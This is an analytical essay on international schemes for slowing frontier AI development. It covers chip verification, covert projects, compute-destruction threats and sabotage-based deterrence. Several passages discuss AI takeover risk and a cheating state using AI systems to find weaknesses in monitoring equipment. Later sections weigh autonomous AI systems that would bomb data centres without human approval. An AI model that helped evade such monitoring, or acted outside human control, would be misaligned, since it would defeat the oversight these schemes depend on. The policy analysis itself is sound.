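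Inspectors would begin with chips because they are easier to count than ideas. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that compute is measurable and that only a few companies have much of it. According to Kokotajlo, about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres that governments could declare. Alexander estimates that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and he treats the other 1.5% as the most that a cheat could hide. The team's median estimate of what a competent Chinese project could actually divert is lower, about 0.5% of the world's compute.

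A government can declare only the chips it knows about. Kokotajlo points out that smuggling could therefore ruin a deal that both sides wanted. If China had lost track of thousands of smuggled chips, it could not prove that none were in a secret laboratory, and the United States would have little reason to believe its denials. For a deal, it matters more that China knows where its chips are than that the United States does. Kokotajlo thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them, because weak enforcement encourages smuggling.

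Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists claims they might want to check, such as that a data centre is running a particular model that has passed certain tests, or that a training run is using the agreed code and data. Amodo builds verification tools, so it has an interest in demand for them. It says it still needs governments and companies to tell it which claims matter most, which suggests that this work is at an early stage.

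The initial pause requires checking that chips are running models and not training them. When many racks of chips train a model together, each rack computes changes to the weights and has to share them with the others. A rack that only runs a finished model sends out little more than the model's answers. Inspectors could therefore remove the fast network between racks and limit the speed of the remaining network.

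If a model has a trillion weights and a full update takes one byte for each, the update is a million megabytes. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to send it, and a training run needs many updates. Text answers would still get through easily. A cheat could compress the updates or send them less often, so inspectors might also erase each rack's memory at regular intervals to destroy any half-finished training. That method isn't ready, since an early test took about a day to erase one rack and left more than 100 terabytes of its memory untouched.

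Random checks could catch much of what the speed limit misses. A device records what goes into and comes out of a rack, and inspectors rerun a small sample on another machine to see whether the declared model gives the same output. If they check one computation in 1,000, someone who carries out 1,000 forbidden computations has a 37% chance of escaping notice (0.999 to the power of 1,000). After 5,000, the chance is below 1%. Sampling is therefore likely to catch a large training run but would usually miss a single short violation.

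These checks could expose a company's methods or its customers' data if the inspectors own the machine that repeats the computations, but if the company owns it, the inspectors have less reason to trust the result. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, treats this trade-off between transparency and security as one of the main difficulties. Another is that a government can show inspectors everything that happens in one data centre but cannot prove that no other exists.

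Finding hidden chips also gets harder as the total number of chips grows. If a million hidden chips would be dangerous, inspectors must account for 99% of chips when the world has 100 million, and 99.9% when it has a billion. Plan A allows the total to grow, so inspectors have to keep improving.

Time is a bigger problem than money for verification. 80,000 Hours estimates that the first round of equipment would cost less than $10 billion, plus 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. Alexander thinks the technology would take one or two years to prepare, so if a president first considers verification when negotiations open, the equipment won't be ready when they end.

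Some critics fear that rules about chips would lead to a surveillance state. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that most of the harm from drug laws came from enforcement, through police raids and cartels, whereas chip rules would probably just raise the price of chips by a few per cent. The price of a given amount of computation falls by about 30% a year anyway. This argument is good while dangerous AI requires a huge data centre, but it would be weaker if a university computer were enough. Alexander accepts that preventing dangerous AI entirely in that case might require measures that look authoritarian.

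### Covert projects

AI 2040 includes a separate branch about cheating. In it, the Chinese Communist Party hides a laboratory full of smuggled chips under a hydroelectric power station, which supplies its electricity. The laboratory has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The world has about 200 million, roughly half of them used for AI research, so the open projects have about 200 times as much research compute. AI 2040 estimates that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

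Kokotajlo also argues that if a few smuggled chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the leading companies, with vastly more chips, could do it in months. Anyone who is very afraid of covert projects should then be even more afraid of the present race. This is a good reason to prefer the deal to no deal, but it doesn't show that the deal would hold. Under Plan A, the open projects deliberately hold back while the covert one doesn't, so their lead in speed would be smaller than their lead in chips.

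He answers that the open projects could adjust their pace to stay ahead. That seems workable if governments have a fair idea of what the covert project is doing. If they have only a suspicion, both sides have a reason to hurry, as they did before the deal.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other parties to act, at around 20%. It rates the 50% risk of breakdown or decline as more serious. If the two risks were independent, the chance of escaping both for ten years would be 40%. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

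Openness helps a cheat as well as a regulator. The author of *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* compares three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Share of progress that a covert project could use | Share of safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency: companies publish nearly all code and methods | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency: isolated auditors and researchers release agreed findings | 24% | 40% |
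| Algorithmic security: isolated auditors and researchers report almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

The first column assumes that half of all progress comes from better algorithms and data, and half from training compute, which a thief can obtain by stealing weights. Under total transparency, 67% of the first half leaks and 10% of the second, which makes about 38%. (The post labels the 67% as the share defended, but the totals only work if it is the share leaked.)

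On these estimates, moving from filtered to total transparency more than doubles what the public learns and gives a covert project 14 percentage points more of the progress. Total transparency is the better choice if regulators would otherwise make serious mistakes, which is the main fear behind the plan. Someone who thinks a covert project is likely and hard to find might reasonably choose the filtered version.

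### What if few chips are enough?

All of these controls lose their value if researchers find a way to build very capable AI with few chips. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks they probably will, and that the discovery would then spread because researchers publish their ideas. He would restrict advanced AI research to people with a security clearance and make it a serious crime to pass on what they learn. He would also keep Chinese officials in American laboratories at all times, and American officials in Chinese ones.

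One of the scenario's authors was open to a stricter version with such limits on speech but worried that they would make it harder for outsiders to judge risks and safety claims. Defenders of the plan also answered that it already includes substantial efforts to slow algorithmic progress. Secrecy would also let both governments use a discovery covertly.

Alexander responds by treating cheap AI as a deadline. Chips and algorithms improve every year, and once ordinary academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous system, no agreement between distrustful states can be enforced. He concludes that the parties should get what they need from the deal within a few decades. He thus accepts much of the objection. Plan A works only if the slowdown achieves its purpose before the deadline, and nobody knows when the deadline will arrive.

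One contributor to the scenario prefers a variant that heavily restricts the chip supply but lets algorithms improve. He thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Kokotajlo finds the variant reasonable but likes it less, because governments can destroy chips but cannot make people forget an algorithm.

### Who decides what is allowed?

Inspectors can report what a company is doing, but someone still has to decide whether it may continue. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the plan's openness but argues that the plan is only half a deal because it has no procedure for making such decisions.

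*Total research transparency would be nice* treats openness as the main mechanism. Each party sees the other's research, objects to what it dislikes, and negotiates. Kokotajlo gives the example of a Chinese company working on AI that keeps learning on the job, which might make current alignment methods useless. The logs would reveal the work, journalists would report it, and China's regulator might stop it. If the regulator did not, the United States could complain, then threaten tariffs, and as a last resort destroy China's newer chips, which would mean losing its own newer chips too. More frightening projects would be less likely to go ahead.

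But this describes bargaining rather than a procedure, so the results would depend on how much each side could bear to lose. A project with a moderate chance of disaster might continue because nobody would wreck their own economy to stop it. Kokotajlo himself says his greatest concern is that regulators will approve something dangerous. He thinks any plan to build superintelligence has this problem, and that Plan A at least gives regulators more time and better information.

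Bargaining also rewards bad faith. A state could call its rival's best method unsafe simply to slow the rival down. Cheating could bring the same advantage, even if the cheating state never came near superintelligence. For example, a state could gain time through a seemingly minor breach, such as raising false alarms or interfering with monitoring equipment, if its rival had to stop work while inspectors investigated.

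Plan A reduces this incentive in two ways. Both countries work under the same ceiling, so any method forbidden to one is also forbidden to the other. And because companies publish their research, a country facing a delay can still learn what the other has found. Neither fully solves the problem, since the same delay could cost one economy far more than the other. It would probably help to hear complaints on a fixed timetable, before technical judges whom both sides had accepted in advance.

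### A single project

A centralised project would avoid some of these disputes by putting the best researchers and most of the chips under one management. It might be national, like the US National Project that Barnett and Scher describe, or several states might run it together and forbid similar work elsewhere. Members of a joint project would all have people inside it, so they would not need to compare the methods of many companies. They would still need inspectors to look for covert projects.

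Theft and sabotage are more serious for a single project because everything worth stealing is in one place. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines the security of data centres, hardware supply chains, staff and the chain of command. Harris and Harris take no position on whether the United States should launch such a project, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. They argue that a project begun today might fail from the start because of existing weaknesses, and that many critical data-centre parts come mostly or only from China. A joint project that included China would reduce the risk from this dependence, but its members would have to share their most valuable secrets with a rival that might leave.

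The people in charge would hold extraordinary power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* identifies exclusive access to the most capable systems as one of the conditions that could let a small group seize control of a state. Its proposed remedies include sharing access to AI capabilities, dividing decision-making authority, and designing any centralised project to resist a coup. Kokotajlo can similarly imagine a US president and a company's chief executive fighting over who commands the AI. He therefore objects when critics describe Plan A as a single global regulator. Under Plan A each country regulates its own companies, and the others can see what it has allowed.

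Unlike competing companies, a single project can stop without losing to a rival. But the people deciding whether to stop would also have the most to gain from continuing, and no outside laboratory would have comparable systems for checking their reasoning. Dividing authority among several states would make a reckless decision harder but might also cause deadlock.

### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI proposes that nobody build superintelligence until they can do so safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls a halt the only acceptable response to the risk that misaligned AI takes control. An automated process adjusts an AI system's weights until it performs well, so when the system behaves badly, engineers can't find and correct a faulty line of code as they could in ordinary software. The paper also argues that a halt would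 help with unemployment, misuse and international instability, so people who doubt the danger of misalignment might support it too.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work on technical governance at MIRI, describe a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit dangerous research, but people would keep access to current, safe AI. Because the members would not trust one another, verification is central to the proposal.

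A limit on training gives inspectors a number to check. They can look for undeclared data centres by satellite, visit the declared ones, and use hardware in the chips to confirm how much training takes place. A ban on dangerous research is harder to enforce because a small group can test an idea on a few chips, and someone has to decide which ideas count as dangerous. The objection that Plan A has no decision procedure therefore partly applies to a halt too. But a halt requires fewer decisions, because no one has to approve each new generation of models.

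| | Plan A | One centralised project | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the most capable AI | Many companies, each under its own government | The project's leaders and the state or states behind them | Current owners, since nobody builds anything much more capable |
| What inspectors must establish | Where chips are, what data centres do, and whether research logs are honest | In a joint project, that no member works elsewhere; in a national one, there is no deal to inspect | Where chips are, how large training runs are, and that dangerous research has stopped |
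| Who sets the pace | Governments, which raise a shared ceiling | The project's leaders | The coalition, which keeps the halt until development is safe |
| How it is meant to end | Superintelligence in 2040, with power spread widely | Superintelligence in one institution | Superintelligence much later, if at all |

MIRI and Plan A disagree mainly about duration. If a deal had a 50% chance of surviving each decade, it would have a 25% chance of lasting 20 years and a 12.5% chance of lasting 30. A halt that needed to last decades would then usually end too soon. Alexander notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

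The 50% estimate, however, is for an international slowdown in general, and a halt could be more or less stable. No new systems would emerge that might alarm the parties or tempt them to cheat, but the parties would give up much of the wealth that might persuade them to stay in the agreement. Kokotajlo says he might switch to supporting a halt if he became convinced that such deals could last for decades.

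Supporters of a long halt also need a reason to think the extra years would solve the problem. In the discussion of AI 2040, one commenter suggested using them to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to do about AI. An author replied that raising it across the whole population would almost certainly take more than 30 years, and that smarter people might build superintelligence faster. Scher and colleagues tie the end of the halt to safety rather than a date. That avoids a premature deadline, but people who already disagree about whether AI is safe may disagree just as much about when the halt should end.

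### Would governments agree?

A plan that is easy to inspect can still be politically impossible to pass. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. *AI 2040* assumes that the American president makes only good choices. It acknowledges this and gives something like Plan A only a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

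Kokotajlo answers that governments can change their minds quickly. The Trump administration opposed almost all AI regulation, then used export controls to stop the release of a Claude model because it feared that users could get around the safeguards. He also points to the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union became allies soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and coordinated closely even as the Soviets spied on the American atomic bomb project. But it took an invasion to make these enemies work together, and a comparable shock from AI might come too late for a plan that needs a year or more of preparation.

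Both governments would also have to hold beliefs that make them want a deal at the same time. Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably don't worry much about losing control of AI and believe time favors them. They would want a deal if they came to fear AI, or if they concluded that America's advantage in chips would keep them behind. But evidence that China cannot catch up would also encourage Washington to carry on alone. Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want an agreement.

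He hopes that fear of concentrated power will persuade others to support a deal. Employees, soldiers and ordinary voters in the United States have reason to worry about a president or chief executive with an army of AI systems, and every foreign government has even more reason. But the few people with the most to gain from a race would also have to sign the deal or obey it.

Other countries would also have to agree. The plan puts America's new data centres in Mongolia and China's in Canada, where the rival could reach them if the deal collapsed. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, said that if she were a Canadian citizen she might protest quite a lot. He replied that the parties could choose other hosts, and that a poor country left out of the AI boom might welcome the money, a share in the data centres and some influence over how AI develops.

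A host would have that influence because it could seize or destroy the data centres itself. But the plan chooses hosts partly because they could not keep a powerful neighbour out. A government that accepted would be inviting a foreign army to cross its border in a crisis, and a later government might refuse to honour the arrangement. Negotiators would therefore need to treat the hosts as parties to the deal from the beginning.

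Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has criticised the plan's focus on rivalry between states. Rodriguez summarised the argument to Kokotajlo as saying that domestic concerns might shape each country's AI policy more than the race does. Kokotajlo largely agreed. AI 2040 assumes that America cannot regulate its own companies until China does the same, although many Americans already want strict rules whatever other countries do. Kokotajlo now wishes the story had begun with America regulating its own companies and then inviting China to match it.

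As a first step, he suggests requiring the leading companies to use no more than 20% of their compute for research and training. He thinks they now use about half, so research compute would fall by around 60%. He guesses progress would slow by 25 to 50%. Officials could check compliance without reading anyone's code, because they would only need to know roughly what each data centre was doing.

Kokotajlo expects China to catch up only a little, because Chinese developers copy so many American ideas that slower progress in America would also slow China. If they copy less than he thinks, the United States would give up part of its lead before it had any agreement. He accepts some of that risk, partly because he gives even odds that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, and in the story the deal with China does not begin until 2029.

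## Building up chips during a pause, and the threat to destroy them

Plan A holds back AI software but lets companies keep building chips, so if the deal collapsed, the race would resume with far more compute. Tom Davidson raises this objection in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, comparing the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with wooden structures for studying the fire.

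Along with chips, countries accumulate chip factories, and eventually robots that build factories, which would let them replace lost data centres quickly. Researchers also keep finding new methods, which Plan A requires them to publish even if governments then ban their use. A party that broke the deal could start using all the banned methods almost at once. As chips and published methods spread, more companies and countries can attempt an intelligence explosion.

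### The chips that exist now

Epoch AI, a research institute, counts AI chips in H100 equivalents, so a chip that does 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and the world's stock tripled during that year. Perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, since buyers need weeks or months to install new chips.

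Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the whole stock will eventually grow at the same rate. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs, the chips it makes for Google, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. That is more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock would grow 2.25-fold a year from March 2025, reaching the equivalent of 100 million H100s by December 2027. That growth rate implies about 18 million at the end of 2025, so the forecast was, if anything, slightly low.

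Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They rent much of it out, so the chips are often used by other companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These add up to about 6 million, probably less than half of the compute then running. Much of the rest recommends posts and adverts, serves cloud customers or runs smaller models. A government that needed more compute quickly could take over that capacity without building anything.

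*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States has most of the world's AI supercomputer performance and that China comes second. Two analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk each estimated China's compute without seeing the other's result. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one of them explains that counting chips gave about 2.7 million H100-equivalents and counting workloads gave about 2.8 million, though both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. The 2.7 million figure includes smuggled chips and computing rented from Western clouds.

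Smuggling accounts for a large part of China's AI chips. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 diverted H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's compute. Customs records also suggest smuggling on this scale. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

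The median estimate is larger than the 500,000 in AI 2040's secret laboratory. But a chip that an American exporter has lost track of may be running openly in a Chinese company's data centre, where Beijing could find and declare it.

Hoarded chips are harder to find in these data. Epoch AI counts a chip once its maker has delivered it, often to a company that assembles servers, and leaves out unsold inventory. Its data therefore can't distinguish a chip hidden in a warehouse from one waiting to be installed. The totals can also contain large errors. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI corrected an error in April 2026 that had inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, twice the size of that secret laboratory. According to the same log, Epoch AI began including smuggled Nvidia chips on 30 April, but the notes to its *AI Chip Owners* still list them as excluded. Inspectors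 would need much more accurate counts than those of outside researchers, though access to company records should help.

### How extra chips speed up an intelligence explosion

Davidson starts from the AI Futures Project's own projections. Compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of five) a year from 2030 to 2033, for a total of 2.1 orders of magnitude, or roughly 100-fold. Growth continues at that rate for one more year and then slows to about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. By 2040 this adds 0.7 + (6 × 0.2) = 1.9 orders of magnitude, roughly another 100-fold.

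With more compute, a developer can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, 100 times as much compute would make it about 25 times faster (5 × 5), and 10,000 times as much would make it about 625 times faster (5 × 5 × 5 × 5).

| Deal collapses in | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Length, if it would have taken a year in 2030 |
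|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 12 months |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | About 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 | About 14 hours |

Davidson rounds the last figure to 600 times and says the explosion might take a day. Kokotajlo accepts the general point. He told 80,000 Hours that countries a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033.

The result depends heavily on the two growth assumptions. If compute tripled each year, as it did in 2025, there would be 27 times as much by 2033, and the explosion would run ten times faster and take about five weeks. If ten times the compute made the explosion only three times faster, it would take about 41 days in 2033 and four and a half days in 2040. Even these slower explosions would leave governments very little time. The 14-hour figure is the most doubtful, because it applies the same speedup to each of four successive tenfold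 increases in compute, and some experiments cannot start until others have finished.

The speed makes the pause less stable. A project that could reach superintelligence in two weeks might gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone stopped it, so a government that suspects its rival of preparing such a project has a reason to go first. If the deal fails and everyone races, they also have less time to notice that a system is misaligned.

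How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the deal. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster adds little risk. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, and thinks a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, has much more reason to worry about the new chips.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that both people put the risk of an AI takeover at 2% if the deal holds. The pessimist puts it at 90% with no deal and 95% if a deal collapses with its chips intact, and so should sign unless the chance of such a collapse is above about 95%. The optimist puts it at 10% with no deal and 50% after such a collapse, and so should refuse if the chance of such a collapse is above about 17%. Two people can therefore agree about the extra chips and still disagree about Plan A.

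### How compute destruction would work

To address this buildup of chips, the AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction, which is meant to return AI development to roughly its earlier pace if the deal collapses.

Kokotajlo describes two ways a rival country could disable the chips. Engineers could design new chips to stop working unless they regularly receive a code from the rival, so Beijing could shut down American chips by withholding the code. The rival could also send troops to the new data centres in Mongolia or Canada. Kokotajlo expects that staff there would wreck their own chips rather than hand them over. He prefers foreign sites because Chinese missiles landing in northern Virginia could start a world war.

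Some people told Kokotajlo that politicians would never trust a technical switch, and others said that America would never build its data centres in Mongolia. He suggests using both methods. He also expects disputes over which countries may destroy what, and thinks it "very plausible" that these could prevent a good agreement.

Each country would also keep some chips in cold storage, which the rival could not threaten. These reserves would match what the country had before the deal. Davidson reports how AI 2040 divides the world's compute:

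| | United States | China | Rest of the world | US–China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In use in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% | 1.75 to 1 |
| In cold storage | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10 to 1 |

If the world's compute in 2030 is one unit, the United States is using 3,500 units in 2040 and China 2,000. If the reserves equal the world's 2030 compute, destruction leaves the United States with 0.8 units and China with 0.08. An intelligence explosion would again be slow, but faster than in 2030, because researchers would still know everything they had learned since.

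The American lead would meanwhile have grown from about 2:1 to 10:1. That probably makes the deal easier to sell in Washington, since the United States would regain its old advantage if the deal failed. It also makes the two threats unequal, because destroying everyone's new chips would improve the American position relative to China's, whichever country did it. An American president thinking of cheating therefore has less reason to fear the chips' destruction than a Chinese leader does.

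If nobody destroys anything, the deal favors China. It would have more than half as much compute as the United States, full knowledge of the published methods, and what Davidson considers a stronger industrial base. He fears this could give China a decisive strategic advantage and lead to a single global dictator. He still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises this risk.

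### Can anyone find and stop a breach in time?

On Davidson's figures, governments would have about two weeks to stop an intelligence explosion in 2033. If inspectors took two days to notice it, leaders took three to decide and soldiers took one to act, the response would take six of those days. In 2040 an explosion would take only about 14 hours, so the same six-day response would come too late.

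Davidson also expects a competent cheat to compromise the monitoring equipment before starting the explosion in secret. It would prepare to defend its own data centres and to destroy its rival's as soon as anyone raised the alarm. It would also continually copy the new weights and methods to a safe place. Losing its chips would then do it much less harm, because it would start rebuilding with better AI than anyone else had. Millions of AI systems as good as human experts could help it look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson proposes training AI systems everywhere to refuse such work, but admits this is tricky because the engineers who protect the equipment have to look for the same weaknesses.

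Kokotajlo relies on the public research logs, which would appear in real time. They would work well against a company that drifts into dangerous research while obeying the rules, and a sudden gap in them would also be a warning. They wouldn't help much against a state that publishes false logs, which is what Davidson worries about.

People would also have to agree on what they had seen. In the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critic contrasts this with nuclear warning systems, where radar can detect a missile launch and each side knows the other can detect it. With AI, leaders would depend on experts who often disagree.

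Once leaders decided to act, withholding the codes would be quickest. If each chip needed a new code every hour, all the chips would stop within an hour, unless the cheat had secretly disabled the mechanism. Seizing data centres would take longer, and the cheat could fly in troops to hold them. Davidson therefore suggests banning each country's forces from the whole area around its own data centres.

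Data centres are easy to damage. Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. The strikes caused regional outages. They were part of Iran's retaliation for the US and Israeli attack in February, according to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. Disrupting three sites in a war already under way is a much smaller task than destroying nearly every chip a superpower has added in ten years, and doing so before the superpower can copy its models elsewhere.

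A third strong country makes this harder still. If Europe caught up, it would presumably put some data centres within America's reach and some within China's. The United States could then destroy only part of Europe's compute and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. Davidson notes that China and Europe could instead run an intelligence explosion together, which the United States couldn't stop.

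### Would a government carry out the threat?

Davidson worries most about whether countries would be willing to carry out the threat. The scheme's name recalls mutually assured destruction between nuclear powers, but fear of retaliation has the opposite effect here. In the nuclear case, it deters the United States from attacking Russia first, because Russia would launch its own weapons in response. With compute destruction, a country can break the deal without attacking anything. Its rival would have to strike first to enforce the deal, so fear of retaliation discourages enforcement.

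If the United States started a secret intelligence explosion and China found out, China could destroy America's new data centres and lose its own in return, or it could join the race and both countries would keep their chips. If it attacked, China would immediately lose a large part of its economy and be left with a tenth of America's compute, facing a rival that had already saved its best models. An American president who expected China to join the race instead might decide that cheating was safe.

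Destroying data centres alone would not be enough, so Plan A also confines chip factories and robots to zones that the rival can easily destroy. Davidson thinks that by the late 2030s, carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy. He points out that Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and he expects far greater pressure against destroying the factories.

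When Rodriguez put this objection to Kokotajlo on 80,000 Hours, he agreed that the costs would be huge and said that they should be. He argued that the expense would keep governments from threatening destruction over tariffs, and that they would use it only to prevent something worse than those losses, such as a rival about to conquer the world or build AI that nobody could control.

Kokotajlo also described how the threat might fail. In his scenario, a new American president favours AI, alignment research has made real progress, and American companies announce that they can see a safe path to superintelligence. Other governments are unconvinced, but they think things will probably be fine and are unwilling to wreck their economies over a small chance of disaster. The United States goes ahead despite the threat, and they don't carry it out. Kokotajlo considers this much better than the present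 course, because everyone would have had several more years to study the risks and, in this scenario, nobody would think the danger great enough to act.

His reply is convincing about an open bid for world domination, which would frighten any government into considering desperate measures. It is less convincing about mistakes, because governments may be wrong about the risk. If they are, the extra chips make the mistake harder to correct. A company that misjudges alignment during a year-long intelligence explosion may have months to notice, but in 2033 it might have two weeks.

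Davidson suggests that as the stock of chips grows, governments program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres whenever they detect a breach. The systems would act without human approval, so a cheat could no longer count on people hesitating. But if such a system had even a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, it would have nearly a 10% chance of destroying much of the world economy by mistake within ten years. The proposal would also give AI systems a power comparable to control of nuclear weapons, which Plan A withholds from them until about 2040.

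A less drastic option might be to let chips restart when the codes resume. China could then suspend American data centres for a day while inspectors looked into an alarm, and a false alarm would halt work for a day rather than ruin an economy. Leaders would probably find this easier to use than bombs, but also easier to abuse in a trade dispute. Kokotajlo wants the consequences to be severe in order to prevent such abuse.

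Someone might be tempted to trigger even the expensive version. The critic in the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* imagines that China, if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's does, might trigger the destruction on purpose and come out ahead despite its smaller reserve. An unstable president could also trigger it for no good reason. Friedman likewise argues that deliberately making infrastructure vulnerable does not necessarily bring stability. American and Chinese leaders would consider such cases before signing.

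### Freezing hardware instead

Governments could avoid most of the problem by never building the extra chips. Davidson proposes that they ban new data centres and chip factories at first and let AI improve slowly through better software. If that deal collapsed, countries could start building again, but it would take them a long time, whereas under Plan A the chips would already exist.

Kokotajlo still prefers Plan A, partly because he suspects that much of the danger comes from new kinds of AI rather than more of the same kind. He thinks that running more copies of a familiar model is only slightly riskier, but that a new design can break the methods that kept the old one under control.

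More chips would also make it easier to use safe but inefficient methods, such as having AIs reason in readable language. In Kokotajlo's example, a safe method needs ten times as much compute as a dangerous one. A world adding chips quickly could have enough compute for the safe method within a year or two, but with a fixed supply, switching to it would cut the amount of AI work by a factor of ten. Davidson accepts that growth through hardware is probably safer in this respect, but thinks researchers will eventually have to learn to align the less readable systems.

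A freeze on hardware would also help a covert project, because it could steal new methods but not a data centre. As countermeasures, Davidson suggests tighter security, methods that work only at very large scale, and designing frontier software and chips to work together so that stolen code would run badly on other hardware.

Davidson would start with software because he thinks governments could change course more easily. If they couldn't align the new systems, they could lift the freeze and build chips. Starting with chips would mean having to destroy some of the most valuable property in the world if governments found that they couldn't detect breaches in time. But lifting the freeze would not remove any dangerous methods that researchers had found in the meantime, so Kokotajlo's objection about algorithms still applies. Davidson is unsure which path is safer overall.

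A hardware freeze would be politically hard to start. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of American output, and a freeze would stop much of that at once. Plan A postpones the loss until the chips are destroyed, which may never happen. A freeze would also preserve America's ten-to-one lead over China, which Washington would like but which might lead Beijing to refuse to sign.

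A freeze also would not remove the danger from existing chips. The five big American owners together have more than ten million H100-equivalents, at least six times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A government that broke the agreement could put most of those chips into one project.

There are options between no growth in compute and a 10,000-fold increase. Ten times as much compute as in 2030 would be enough for the safe but inefficient method in Kokotajlo's example. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would also shorten a year-long intelligence explosion to about ten weeks, and that another tenfold increase would shorten it to two weeks. A deal could therefore allow the first tenfold increase and make any further growth depend on drills that showed how quickly inspectors could detect a staged breach and how quickly governments could stop the chips.

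## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in March 2025, can start without a signed agreement, unlike Plan A and the draft treaties. It requires only that each government expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance through AI.

### Why a state would act before its rival finished

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government has a reason to disable a rival's superintelligence project early, because waiting risks its survival whether or not the rival keeps control of the AI. A rival that keeps control could dominate every other state, while one that loses control endangers everyone, including countries that took no part.

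The danger of losing control of an AI gives even friendly states a reason to object. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues think officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control, and the rest of the world would share that risk without agreeing to it.

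*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterrence mainly against an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces their successors. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, ten years of AI development would take one year.

*Superintelligence Strategy* considers the usual alternatives to deterrence worse. It argues that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armies want the capabilities it would ban and neither side could trust the other to stop. A national project to build superintelligence first would be visible from space and would invite attack during construction.

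### The ladder, and the rules for using it

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible responses from mildest to most severe. Espionage comes first, followed by covert sabotage that slows or spoils a training run. Open cyberattacks come next, then physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, which they think are probably unnecessary. The most severe responses are broader hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI. A government that starts with the mildest responses gives its rival several chances to back down.

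They recommend several measures to stop this from turning into a war:

- Governments explain the ladder to one another, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of an invasion.
- Companies build large data centres far from cities.
- States improve their cyberattacks, so that they have less need for missiles.
- Inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only serve customers. AI inspectors might one day report whether a site complies without revealing anything else about it.
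- Exporting countries stop chip smuggling, because threats may not restrain terrorists or reckless regimes.
- Rivals agree not to fortify their data centres.

The last measure is modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first.

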